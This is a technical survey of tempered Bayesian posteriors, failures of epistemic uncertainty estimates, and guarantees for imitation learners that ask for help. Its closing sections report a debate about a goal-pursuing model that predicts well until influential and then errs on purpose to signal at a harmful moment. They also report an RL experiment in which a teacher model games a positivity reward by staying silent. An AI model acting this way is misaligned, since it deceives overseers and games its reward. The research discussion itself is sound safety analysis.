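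### When temperature hardly matters

In a simple model with plenty of data, none of these choices has much effect on predictions. Suppose we estimate the mean of a Gaussian with known variance 1, starting from a flat prior. After $n$ observations the posterior for the mean has variance $T/n$, so the predictive variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y^* \mid D) = 1 + \frac{T}{n}.$$

With a flat prior, tempering the whole posterior is the same as tempering only the likelihood. At $n = 10$, raising $T$ from 1 to 10 increases the predictive variance from 1.1 to 2. At $n = 10{,}000$, the same change increases it from 1.0001 to 1.001. If the true noise variance is 4, the predictive distribution at $n = 10{,}000$ has the right width only when $T = 30{,}000$.

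McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that if the posterior concentrates around one best parameter value and the model is smooth enough there, all temperatures within a fixed range give almost the same predictions in large samples. The result also holds for misspecified models. In that case even the best available model may be badly calibrated, and tempering the likelihood does not correct it. Temperature can still matter in small samples, and in their coin-flip simulations it affected predictions even with 100 observations.

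The temperature may also grow with the sample size. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) studies temperatures chosen from the data. In a simulated regression where the model leaves out one of three relevant inputs, the temperature from SafeBayes settled at a roughly constant value as the sample grew. Cross-validation on the log-loss of the averaged prediction gave temperatures that grew roughly in proportion to $n$.

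The formula above suggests why. The missing input has a coefficient of 1, so it makes the noise variance 1 higher than the model assumes. The model has no parameter for extra noise, but a very wide posterior can have a similar effect. At $\lambda = n$, uncertainty about the two remaining coefficients adds about 1 to the predictive variance on average. But the prior then has as much weight as the data and pulls both coefficients halfway to zero.

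Ray and colleagues identify how fast the temperature can grow before such side effects appear. The posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate only if the temperature grows more slowly than $n$. The posterior mean is equivalent to that estimate in large samples only if the temperature grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$.

These results may not carry over to large neural networks. McLatchie and colleagues say that Bayesian neural networks never meet the assumptions behind these results, since many weight settings can be equally good. Networks also often have more weights than training examples, so their posteriors need not concentrate. In linear regression with $d$ coefficients, $n$ observations, a flat prior and noise variance 1, the predictive variance averaged over the training inputs is $1 + Td/n$, so the effect of $T$ grows with the number of coefficients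 per observation. With 5,000 coefficients and 10,000 observations, raising $T$ from 1 to 10 increases the variance from 1.5 to 6. If there are more coefficients than observations, the data leave some combinations of coefficients undetermined, and only the prior limits the uncertainty about them.

McLatchie and colleagues suggest they have shown that the cold posterior effect is more universal. That seems too strong. They prove that performance becomes nearly the same across temperatures, whereas networks trained on augmented photographs gain several percentage points of accuracy from cooling.

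Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024), in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, draw attention to a formula by Sumio Watanabe that covers both kinds of model. For large $n$, the expected test loss of the averaged prediction is approximately

$$L^* + \frac{1}{n}\Big[T\,(\ell - \nu) + \nu\Big],$$

where $L^*$ is the loss of the best available model and $\ell$ and $\nu$ are positive numbers that depend on the model and the data source. For a correct, regular model with $d$ parameters, both numbers equal $d/2$, so the temperature cancels. For neural networks they are generally unknown, and $\nu$ itself changes with $T$. The formula therefore allows temperature to matter in a network but doesn't predict which temperature is best.

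### Why the two fields disagree

Ng and colleagues argue that statistics and deep learning have different goals and different data. Statisticians often want the posterior to concentrate on the best model, or intervals that contain the true value at the stated rate. They usually have small, noisy datasets and models with few parameters. Deep learning researchers mostly want good predictions, and they train large networks on data with almost no label noise.

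Whether warming or cooling helps may depend largely on whether the model understates or overstates the noise. Warming helps in the regression with easy points because the model understates the noise at the other points, while cooling helps on curated photographs, where a Bayesian network probably overstates the label noise.

Ng and colleagues use this idea to choose a temperature. They rescale the tempered label probabilities to sum to 1, then fit the weights and the temperature together by maximum likelihood. Unlike SafeBayes, this method can choose a temperature above or below 1. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, the chosen temperature raised accuracy from 88.4% at $T = 1$ to 92.8%. Without augmentation, accuracy rose from 89.1% to 89.9%, which is evidence of a mild cold posterior effect in a setting where Izmailov and colleagues found none. On a small concrete-strength regression dataset,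 $T = 1$ did about as well as any other temperature.

The priors in the two settings may also be wrong in opposite directions. If the prior variance for an unknown mean is 100 times too large, warming the likelihood to $\lambda = 100$ gives the same posterior mean as the correct prior would. If it is 100 times too small, cooling the likelihood to $\lambda = 0.01$ does the same. Grünwald and van Ommen saw the first case in an experiment with a correct likelihood. The prior variance of the coefficients was about 1,000 times too large, and SafeBayes beat the ordinary posterior. The strong cold posterior effect described earlier, in networks with an extremely narrow prior, fits the second case.

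The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Wenzel and colleagues found a cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 at every prior variance they tried, so a prior that is too narrow can't be the only cause. In the toy experiment by Noci and colleagues, cooling helped even though they suspected that the prior favoured overly complicated functions, much as in the statisticians' examples. The type of tempering may matter. Noci and colleagues cooled the whole posterior, which also narrows a Gaussian prior, whereas warming only the likelihood gives the prior more weight. Both changes can therefore counteract a prior that is too wide.

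## Why can measured epistemic uncertainty vanish while the model is still wrong?

The usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty measures how much the members of an ensemble, or the samples from a posterior, disagree. An error they all make does not affect their disagreement, so the estimate can fall to zero while the error stays the same size.

Suppose the true value at some input is $f$ and member $j$ predicts $f + b + e_j$, where $b$ is an error common to all members and $e_j$ varies between them. The variance across members is the variance of $e_j$, because $b$ drops out. If three members predict 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, their variance is 0.007 whether the true value is 5 or 7. Adding members from the same model class doesn't help, as Kato and colleagues point out, because none of them can represent a truth outside that class. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), on machine learning in physics, makes the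 same distinction between known sources of error, such as a detector's limited resolution, and unnoticed faults in the model. Standard methods of propagating uncertainty cannot capture these unnoticed faults.

A shared fault can still affect the spread of the models' estimates a little. *When precision exceeds fidelity* (2026), which studies imperfect simulators, shows that this happens when the fault shifts the estimates by different amounts. If a missing effect shifts one model's estimate by 1.0 and another's by 1.2, their average is wrong by 1.1, but the standard deviation of the two estimates is only 0.1.

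### Noise, bias and variance

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, use a standard decomposition to show what the epistemic estimate leaves out. For squared error at a single input, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \hat f)^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(f - \bar f)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Here $f$ is the true mean, $\hat f$ is the prediction of one trained network, and $\bar f$ is the average prediction over possible training datasets and random choices in training. The noise is aleatoric. Bias and variance are both epistemic, since better knowledge could remove them, but the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty covers only variance.

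Bias has two parts. Approximation error is the gap between the truth and the best available model, so it is what misspecification of the model class produces. Estimation bias is the gap between the best available model and the average trained network. Variance also has two parts, which the law of total variance separates:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\gamma}(\hat f \mid D)\big]}_{\text{training procedure}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{D}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[\hat f \mid D]\big)}_{\text{data}},$$

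where $\gamma$ stands for random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give nearly the same list of sources for physicists. They note that both kinds of variance vanish with unlimited data and ideal training, but approximation error, the error of the best available model, remains until someone changes the model. More data therefore reduces only the part of the error that the estimate can measure.

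### How an error becomes noise

Many regression networks have two outputs, a mean $\hat f(x)$ and a noise variance $\hat\sigma^2(x)$. People train both by minimising the Gaussian log-loss, which up to a constant is

$$\frac{(y - \hat f)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \hat\sigma^2.$$

Hold the mean fixed, average over possible observations $y$, and set the derivative with respect to $\hat\sigma^2$ to zero. The result is

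$$\hat\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - \hat f)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (f - \hat f)^2.$$

The learned noise variance is the true noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the mean is wrong by 0.5, the network learns a noise variance of 0.26, and 96% of it is model error. The variance decomposition classifies all of it as aleatoric, so a user would conclude that more data would not help. In the earlier example of a person who strictly alternates between two choices, the whole aleatoric estimate was model error.

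Jiménez and colleagues considered three published changes to this training method, such as fitting the mean before the noise. These can make the mean more accurate, but any remaining error still ends up in the noise estimate.

The formula assumes that the network did not fit its mean to the same observations that determine the noise. When a network overfits, its mean passes close to the noisy training points, so the remaining errors are small and the learned noise is too low. Bias therefore inflates the learned noise mainly where a network underfits.

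If the modeller fixes the noise level in advance, the model's error appears in neither the epistemic nor the aleatoric part of the decomposition. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* fits a straight line to data from a sine wave, with the noise standard deviation fixed at 0.4. As the number of observations increases from 15 to 50 to 250, the posterior concentrates more tightly around the wrong line. *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026), a study of wind power forecasts, adds a bias term to the variance formula to account for such errors. However, it labels this term aleatoric too and does not estimate it.

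When the network does learn the noise, its total uncertainty can be about right, because the total includes the squared bias. Its prediction intervals may contain the correct share of new observations. The error matters to someone who uses only the epistemic part, for example to decide which examples to label next, because they would avoid the region where the model most needs correcting.

### What a ten-member ensemble missed

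Jiménez and colleagues tested a deep ensemble on artificial data with one input between 0 and 1. Below 0.4, the true curve oscillates more than seven times and the data have almost no noise. Above 0.4, the curve is smooth and the noise grows with the input. In a good decomposition, uncertainty should be mostly epistemic below 0.4 and mostly aleatoric above it.

The ensemble had ten networks, each with four hidden layers of 100 units. On the left, its average prediction missed much of the true curve. The learned noise there was far above the true noise, but the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed low because the members made similar errors.

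To see how much of the variance the ensemble captured, the researchers drew 20 datasets from the same source and trained ten networks on each, starting from different random weights. The spread across these 200 networks includes variance from both the data and the training procedure.

| Training points | Ensemble's epistemic estimate | Variance of the 200 networks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.041 |
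| 500 | 0.004 | 0.013 |

The ensemble captured about a sixth of the variance with 100 points and just under a third with 500. One reason it missed the rest is that all its members train on the same dataset, so their disagreement cannot measure how the predictions would change with a different dataset.

The epistemic estimates also omitted bias. The ensemble's average deviation from the true curve was 0.147 with 100 data points and 0.100 with 500, while the estimates correspond to standard deviations of only 0.084 and 0.063. Even the variance across the 200 networks would not have revealed this error, because it also shrank with more data where their average was still far from the curve.

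A second experiment used 1.2 million New York taxi trips. The researchers could not draw new datasets from the source, so they divided the trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. The average variance of the 500 networks was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the training procedure. An ensemble trained on 1% of the trips gave an epistemic uncertainty estimate of 0.0083, close to the variance from the training procedure alone.

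With 100 points in the artificial task, HMC gave an epistemic estimate of 2.131, about 50 times the variance of the 200 networks, although Jiménez and colleagues say that every method they tried underestimates the variance. They attribute such high estimates to a failure to learn the true curve from so little data, but the result still weakens their advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that could be reduced. An approximation that is too wide may give an estimate above the true value, and mean-field inference can also be too wide.

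### Bias when the model class contains the truth

Jiménez and colleagues expect approximation error, the bias from a model class that is too small, to vanish in flexible networks, so they put more weight on estimation bias. That expectation is too optimistic given the limits of universal approximation, but their argument does not depend on it. Every practical network needs some regularization, such as weight decay or ending training early, to keep it from fitting its training data too closely. Regularization reduces variance and increases bias, so it can lower the estimated epistemic uncertainty while making the predictions worse.

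A Gaussian prior has the same effect in a model simple enough to calculate. Suppose the true mean is 3, the prior is centred at 0, and we make four observations with a known noise variance of 1. The model class contains the truth and the likelihood is correct.

| Prior variance | Posterior mean, on average | Squared bias | Posterior variance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2.93 | 0.005 | 0.244 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 0.360 | 0.200 |
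| 0.1 | 0.86 | 4.592 | 0.071 |

A narrower prior corresponds to stronger weight decay. From the first row to the last, the squared bias increases more than 800-fold and the epistemic estimate falls by more than two-thirds.

The posterior variance does account for this bias if the prior is right. Suppose the true mean is drawn from the prior with variance 1. The squared bias then averages 0.04, and the variance of the posterior mean across datasets is 0.16. Their sum is 0.20, exactly the posterior variance. But the true mean in the table is 3, which is surprising under that prior and nearly impossible under the one with variance 0.1. People usually choose the priors of neural networks for convenience, so there is little reason to expect the posterior variance to match the sum of squared bias and variance there.

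This kind of bias also fades with more data. With a prior variance of 1, the squared bias after 100 observations is 0.0009, well below the posterior variance of 0.0099. Approximation error does not fade this way. Jiménez and colleagues did not vary the regularization strength in the oscillating curve experiment, so we cannot tell how much of the ensemble's bias came from regularization.

### Can calibration restore trust in the estimate?

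Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, offers a partial reply for yes-or-no classification. A second-order model gives a distribution over probabilities for each input, such as the set of predictions from an ensemble. Ordinary calibration groups inputs by their average prediction and requires, for example, that half the inputs with an average of 0.5 turn out to be "yes". Epistemic calibration, which Hoarau introduces, groups inputs by the whole distribution $\Psi$:

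$$P\big(Y = 1 \mid \Pi(X) = \Psi\big) = \text{mean of } \Psi,$$

where $\Pi(X)$ is the distribution that the model gives for input $X$.

A two-member ensemble might predict 0.9 and 0.1 on half of the inputs, while both members predict 0.5 on the other half. Its average prediction is then 0.5 on every input. If 70% of the first group and 30% of the second are "yes", the ensemble passes the ordinary test, because half of all the inputs are "yes", but it fails the epistemic test in both groups.

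Hoarau proves that if a model is epistemically calibrated, the spread of its predictions gives no information about the outcome beyond what the average prediction gives. In such a model, two groups of inputs with the same average prediction must have the same share of "yes" outcomes, even if their spreads differ. A wide spread therefore can't indicate that the average is biased. The theorem supports Jiménez and colleagues on this point.

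A second result explains why Hoarau still sees a use for the spread. Let $r$ be the actual share of "yes" in a group, and let $m$ and $v$ be the mean and variance of the predictions there. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Psi}\big[(r - \phi)^2\big] = (r - m)^2 + v.$$

The left side is the average squared error of the individual predictions against the actual share. It equals the epistemic estimate $v$ exactly when the group is calibrated. In the group with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, $v$ is 0.16, but the average squared error is 0.20 if 70% of the inputs are "yes". Hoarau concludes that epistemic uncertainty may be impossible to estimate in general, but that users can trust the estimates of a model that passes this test.

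The two papers use "bias" differently, which limits how far the reply goes. For Jiménez and colleagues, bias is the gap between the prediction and the true probability at each input. Hoarau compares the prediction with a frequency averaged over all inputs in a group, where errors in opposite directions cancel. The model of the alternating person would pass Hoarau's test almost perfectly. After many choices, it always predicts very nearly 0.5 with hardly any spread, and half the choices are A. But the true probability of A is 0 or 1 at every step, so each prediction is wrong by about 0.5. A model can therefore be epistemically calibrated without having learned the pattern, because this calibration means that the spread matches one kind of error.

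Hoarau also measured epistemic calibration on CIFAR-10, after splitting it into ten yes-or-no tasks. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated on a simple artificial problem but did badly on CIFAR-10. Hoarau attributes this to the model being able to draw only straight boundaries between classes. The per-class results suggest a narrower problem, because the error is 0.24 for trucks and rounds to zero for the other nine classes.

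### Larger networks, smaller estimates

Epistemic uncertainty estimates can also collapse for a reason that has little to do with misspecification. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that ensembles of larger networks disagree less. One might expect them to disagree more, because a network with more weights can usually fit the same data in more ways.

They trained networks with two hidden layers, varying the layer width and the number of training examples. They estimated epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble of ten networks and with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at each prediction and treats repeated predictions (here, 30 per input) as posterior samples.

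On MNIST, the epistemic estimate fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, the estimate was low for large networks trained on little data, where theory predicts it should be highest. Fellaji and Pennerath call this region the "hole". Accuracy did not fall in the larger networks, so the low estimates were not a side effect of failed training. In an ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks trained on fewer than about 1,000 images, the epistemic estimate rose with more data instead of falling.

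The hole affected a common use of epistemic uncertainty, recognising inputs unlike the training data. Fellaji and Pennerath tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. Large networks trained on little data gave these photographs a lower average estimate of epistemic uncertainty than CIFAR-10 test images, so detection was worse than random guessing. The same happened with small networks trained on a lot of data, and Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain why.

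Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes an explanation that starts from averaging. Take several ensembles of $M$ networks each, and treat the average prediction of each ensemble as a single member of a larger one. If individual predictions have variance $v$, the averages have variance $v/M$. With 64 networks in each ensemble, the variance between ensembles is 1/64 of the variance between networks, even though the individual networks disagree as much as before. The entropy version behaves in the same way:

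$$\underbrace{I(y; \text{network})}_{\text{all disagreement}} = \underbrace{I(y; \text{ensemble})}_{\text{between ensembles}} + \underbrace{I(y; \text{network} \mid \text{ensemble})}_{\text{within ensembles}}.$$

As $M$ grows, the term that measures disagreement between ensembles goes to zero. Kirsch confirmed this by dividing 24 image networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of different sizes. Larger groups gave lower estimates of epistemic uncertainty on images of house numbers and were slightly worse at recognising those images as unfamiliar.

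Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network already works like an ensemble, because each layer adds up the contributions of many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. To look for the same collapse, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST and widened their layers up to 128-fold.

| | Narrowest networks | Widest networks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy on MNIST | 98.0% | 98.5% |
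| Epistemic estimate on MNIST | 0.0397 | 0.0096 |
| Epistemic estimate on pictures of clothing | 0.228 | 0.110 |
| Detection score for clothing | 0.824 | 0.848 |

The detection score is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of clothing has a higher epistemic estimate than a randomly chosen digit. It rose slightly even though both estimates fell, which is possible because the score depends only on how the inputs rank. A fixed threshold would be less reliable, since a threshold of 0.15 would flag a picture with the average clothing estimate in the narrowest networks but not in the widest.

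Kirsch then searched a single wide network for ten subnetworks, favoring ones that fit the training data and used different weights from each other. Their disagreement came close to that of an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. This is consistent with a hidden ensemble, but the evidence is weak because the search encouraged differences. Kirsch acknowledges that the result does not prove the hypothesis.

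Kirsch also suggests a link to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which differences between starting weights can stop mattering. In the usual version of the theory, trained networks agree exactly only if the function each one computes before training is negligible, because that function still influences its predictions afterwards.

### Why collapse is not misspecification

The MNIST results show that collapse and misspecification are separate problems. The networks were about 98% accurate at every width, so growing error did not cause the uncertainty estimate to fall. In the alternating-person example, by contrast, the model had only one parameter and its posterior was exact, so a better approximation could not have raised the estimate.

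Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) support this distinction in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*. They prove that under an exact posterior, mutual information falls on average as independent examples arrive. They attribute the violations they observed in deep networks to poor approximation of the posterior, not to the measure itself. They then added a term to an ensemble's training loss to make its members disagree as much as possible in the absence of data. The epistemic estimate then fell with more data and rose with model size, and accuracy and calibration did not get worse.

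Despite their success, the new estimates may still be too large or too small. They also may not always need to rise with model size. Earlier work on redundant units showed that a larger network may have many more weight settings that compute the same function, and these add nothing to the disagreement between predictions. Fellaji and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical argument for the second requirement is hard to interpret, because it compares a large model with an average over smaller models rather than with any particular one.

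The distinction matters because the remedy for misspecification can cause epistemic uncertainty to collapse. Someone who suspects that a network is too small may replace it with a larger one. If the epistemic estimate then falls, we can't tell from the estimate alone whether the new model is closer to the truth or its members agree more just because they are wider.

### What cooling does to the estimate

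Cooling lowers the epistemic estimate by design. In linear regression, cooling the whole posterior multiplies its covariance by $T$. The same is approximately true near a peak of a network's posterior, where the shape is often roughly Gaussian. At $T = 0.01$, the epistemic variance of a linear prediction is a hundredth of its value at $T = 1$. The mutual information also falls about a hundredfold when the spread is small. Suppose the samples predict an average probability of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 at $T = 1$. The mutual information is then about 0.02 nats, and at $T = 0.01$ it is about 0.0002 nats. A system that requests help above 0.01 nats would do so at $T = 1$ but not at $T = 0.01$, even though the training data are the same.

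A smaller estimate of epistemic uncertainty can be more accurate. If the model overstates the noise, its ordinary posterior is too wide, and tempering the likelihood can give exactly the right width, as in the earlier example with a noise variance of 0.25. Adlam and colleagues show that for Gaussian process regression, every positive temperature gives a valid posterior under a different prior. In a linear model, cooling also scales all epistemic variances by the same factor, which preserves their ranking and lets a user who knows $T$ undo the change.

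Cooling the whole posterior does more harm where there are no data, because it also narrows the prior. In the earlier example with two weights, the data determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. The table gives the exact predictive variance for an input parallel to the training data and for one perpendicular to them.

| Posterior | In line with the data | At right angles |
|---|---:|---:|
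| Ordinary | 0.048 | 1 |
| Whole posterior cooled to T = 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood tempered at λ = 0.01 | 0.0005 | 1 |

In the second row, the variance at right angles is 0.01, although no observation informs that direction. This is lower than the ordinary posterior's variance for familiar inputs. Tempering only the likelihood leaves this variance at 1.

The usual ways of choosing a temperature do not penalise the loss of disagreement between ensemble members. Accuracy and log-loss depend only on the averaged prediction, so an ensemble whose two members predict 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same score as one whose members both predict 0.5. A temperature that improves the average can therefore remove the disagreement. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* reports that HMC needed a temperature of 0.001 to match SGD on noisy digits. At that temperature, the variance around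 each peak would be about a thousandth of its value at temperature 1, even though noisy images are where a user would most want a warning.

In deep networks, some disagreement can remain after cooling because the posterior has many peaks. *Priors Matter* tested this indirectly with Deep Sea, a task in which an agent has to explore to find a reward. An agent can explore by drawing one network at random from the posterior and acting on its predictions, so a posterior that is too narrow should make the agent stop exploring too soon. Yet an ensemble trained at $T = 0$ did better than the ordinary posterior. Its members started from different weights and probably settled on different peaks, which would have preserved enough disagreement for exploration even with no spread around any single peak.

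## Can an imitator become sure of human behaviour it cannot represent?

An imitator, a system trained to act as another agent would, can become sure of human behaviour it cannot represent, even if it asks for help whenever its models disagree. If its models all miss the same behaviour in the same way, they agree, so the imitator has no reason to ask. The strongest guarantees for safe imitation avoid this problem by assuming that one of the imitator's models exactly describes the demonstrator, the person it learns from.

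### An imitator that asks

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator designed for settings where nobody can undo a mistake. Earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts, which for a driving system would mean getting a new car after every crash. This imitator acts without restarts and can ask the person it imitates to take over at any step.

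It starts with a list of demonstrator models and a prior weight for each. A model gives the probability of every action in every situation. At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the person chose.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designer sets $\alpha$, and a smaller value keeps more models.
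3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the probability left over it asks the person to choose.

Suppose three models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They give action A probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the only other action is B. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the imitator keeps all three. The lowest probabilities are 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, so it asks the remaining 70% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.2$ it drops the third model and asks 20% of the time.

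Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate this with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the choice. This gives $3^{12}$ possible models, about half a million, one of which is correct. A client leaves once the recommendations clearly follow the wrong probabilities. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

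### What the guarantee says

If the imitator has kept the correct model, the lowest probability that any of its kept models assigns to an action is at most the person's own probability of taking it. The imitator therefore never takes an action by itself more often than the person would in the same situation, and never takes one the person would never take.

Let $w$ be the prior weight of the correct model, $\theta_t$ the probability of asking at step $t$, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

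$$P(\text{correct model always kept}) \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\Big] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big).$$

Under the first bound, the imitator will probably never drop the correct model if $\alpha$ is much smaller than $w$. Under the second, the imitator may keep asking forever, but it must ask less and less often, since the sum would otherwise be infinite. Together, the bounds show that the imitator comes to act like the person without asking all the time. A further theorem shows that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge is also unlikely with the imitator.

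The second and third results are very loose. In the travel agency, $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$. If all models start with equal weight, the chance of ever dropping the correct one is below one in a hundred million. But the bound on the sum of cubes is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, while the actual sum cannot have averaged much more than the 487 questions. With these numbers, the theorem about unlikely events also gives no useful bound for even a single step unless the event's probability when the person acts is below roughly $e^{-6 \times 10^{16}}$. The experiment is better evidence than these bounds that the method can be efficient.

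All the theorems assume realizability, which means the correct model must be among the candidate models. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this infeasible in many contexts, because a computational model of a person will always differ from the person in some way. They suggest that the imitator may still be safe if the best available model rarely causes the bad events in question, but they don't prove it.

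### A rare situation the models cannot see

Suppose a driver goes through 99% of green lights (action A) and stops at the other 1% (action B) because a police officer is signalling. The imitator's models take the colour of the light as input, but not the officer's presence or signals. At a green light, each model therefore assigns a fixed probability to A.

After the imitator has observed 10,000 choices, of which 9,900 were A, the posterior for this probability is centred near 0.99. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.99 \times 0.01 / 10{,}000}$, or about 0.001. For simplicity, suppose the imitator keeps the models within three standard deviations, from 0.987 to 0.993. The lowest probability of A is then 0.987 and the lowest probability of B is $1 - 0.993 = 0.007$. These sum to 0.994, so the imitator asks 0.6% of the time.

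When an officer signals, the imitator drives on 98.7% of the time, stops 0.7% of the time and asks 0.6% of the time. These rates are the same at an ordinary green light, because no model can distinguish it from an officer's signal. With more data, the imitator asks less often.

| Choices observed | Models kept | How often it asks | Drives on when an officer signals |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 0.987 to 0.993 | 0.6% | 98.7% |
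| 1,000,000 | 0.9897 to 0.9903 | 0.06% | 98.97% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.98997 to 0.99003 | 0.006% | 98.997% |

The posterior concentrates on the best available model, as the theory of misspecified models predicts. But when an officer signals the driver to stop, that model gives driving on a probability of 0.99, and the person would never do it. Over 1,000 green lights, the imitator drives past an officer about ten times. The suggestion that the imitator is safe if the best available model is safe therefore does not help here.

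A more cautious setting helps only a little. If the imitator keeps every model with at least $10^{-14}$ times the weight of the top one, the range after 10,000 choices is about 0.980 to 0.996. It then asks 1.6% of the time and still drives on at 98% of signals. It asks no more often when an officer is present than when the road is clear, so most of its questions are wasted.

### Is a broad enough class available?

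The failure disappears if the imitator's list of models is broad enough. Suppose the list includes a model that takes the officer into account and predicts every choice correctly. Even if that model started with a tiny prior weight, it would soon have nearly all the posterior weight, as the rule "always alternate" would have in the earlier example.

Michael Cohen bases his defence on this in the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The list could contain every program that computes a policy, with shorter programs getting more prior weight. A system that models the whole world would have to model the computer it runs on, which it cannot do in full detail. An imitator only has to model a person, and it "can just be bigger than the demonstrator". So in principle, the correct model can be on the list.

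However, the officer must also appear in the imitator's inputs. If the camera does not record the signal, no program that uses the camera's images can react to it, however large the program is. The person's behaviour then depends on something missing from the shared history, and adding programs to the list won't help.

The prior weight $w$ of the correct model could also be extremely small. One commenter on the same post guesses that it is below $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a person, and describes a case in which the number of questions must grow in proportion to $1/w$. Each wrong model in this case predicts correctly almost all the time and fails at a different moment from the others, so every failure rules out only one model. Cohen accepts the example but finds it unrealistic. He expects that at first, at least half of the models that outweigh the correct one will mispredict each observation, so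 the imitator can discard them quickly. Discarding them would still take $10^{14}$ observations if each one only halved the weight of the wrong models, although a detailed observation could rule out far more.

Abram Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, objected that no realistic model captures everything about a person. Suppose Sally has many small quirks that can't be predicted from one another, and each leading model correctly predicts a different one. If Sally becomes preoccupied with butter, a good model that happened to predict her taste in flowers but not this may lose so much weight that the imitator drops it. Without realizability, the ranking of the models may also keep changing forever, as in the earlier example of a fair coin and two biased models.

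Cohen replied that bad luck of this kind should affect safe and harmful models equally, and that an intelligent system could combine a model that is accurate about butter with one that is accurate about flowers. This is a good reply when each piece of knowledge is in some model in the class. In the traffic example, the class lacks the needed knowledge, so combining its models would not help.

Demski was more worried about models that pursue their own goals. Such a model might predict well until it had enough influence, then deliberately make an error to trigger a question at a harmful moment. Cohen answered that the model would lose its place in the posterior after one wrong prediction, so it could communicate very little this way. Demski did not accept that a small communication channel would be safe. He also doubted that anyone could apply the method to deep learning, where training normally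 produces one network rather than a ranked list of alternatives.

They didn't settle these disagreements, but Cohen clarified that he had chosen a setting where the realizability problem doesn't arise, rather than solving it. He also said that nobody could compute every hypothesis simpler than a human brain.

### What an optimiser does with the remaining uncertainty

An imitator can also cause problems by being too uncertain. Developers often train a language model to imitate human text and then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward. To stop the model from drifting into strange behaviour, they penalise its KL divergence from the original imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail when the imitator is Bayesian.

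Keeping a system close to an imitator does not guarantee that it stays close to the person being imitated, partly because of the direction in which the divergence is measured. Suppose a person would never take some action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence of the person from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. But a system that always takes the action has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the person.

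The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable model and gives more weight to shorter programs. For each model, there is another that behaves identently until some new kind of event occurs and then switches to maximising the reward. No past observation can distinguish the two. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the second model has about a millionth of the first one's weight. The imitator must therefore assign some probability to the switch, and an optimiser can exploit it. The total KL divergence this requires depends mainly on how simply one can describe the reward and the new event. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet occurred, which provably happens extremely slowly.

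An experiment tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model, as the imitator. A second system, also built on Mixtral, played a teacher in a chat and received reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its total KL divergence from the imitator was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation of 256 tokens (the pieces of text that a model handles). The teacher learned to say nothing most of the time, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, and continuing the silence added little. Another language model judged the original Mixtral's teaching better than the 10-nat system's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat system's in 89%.

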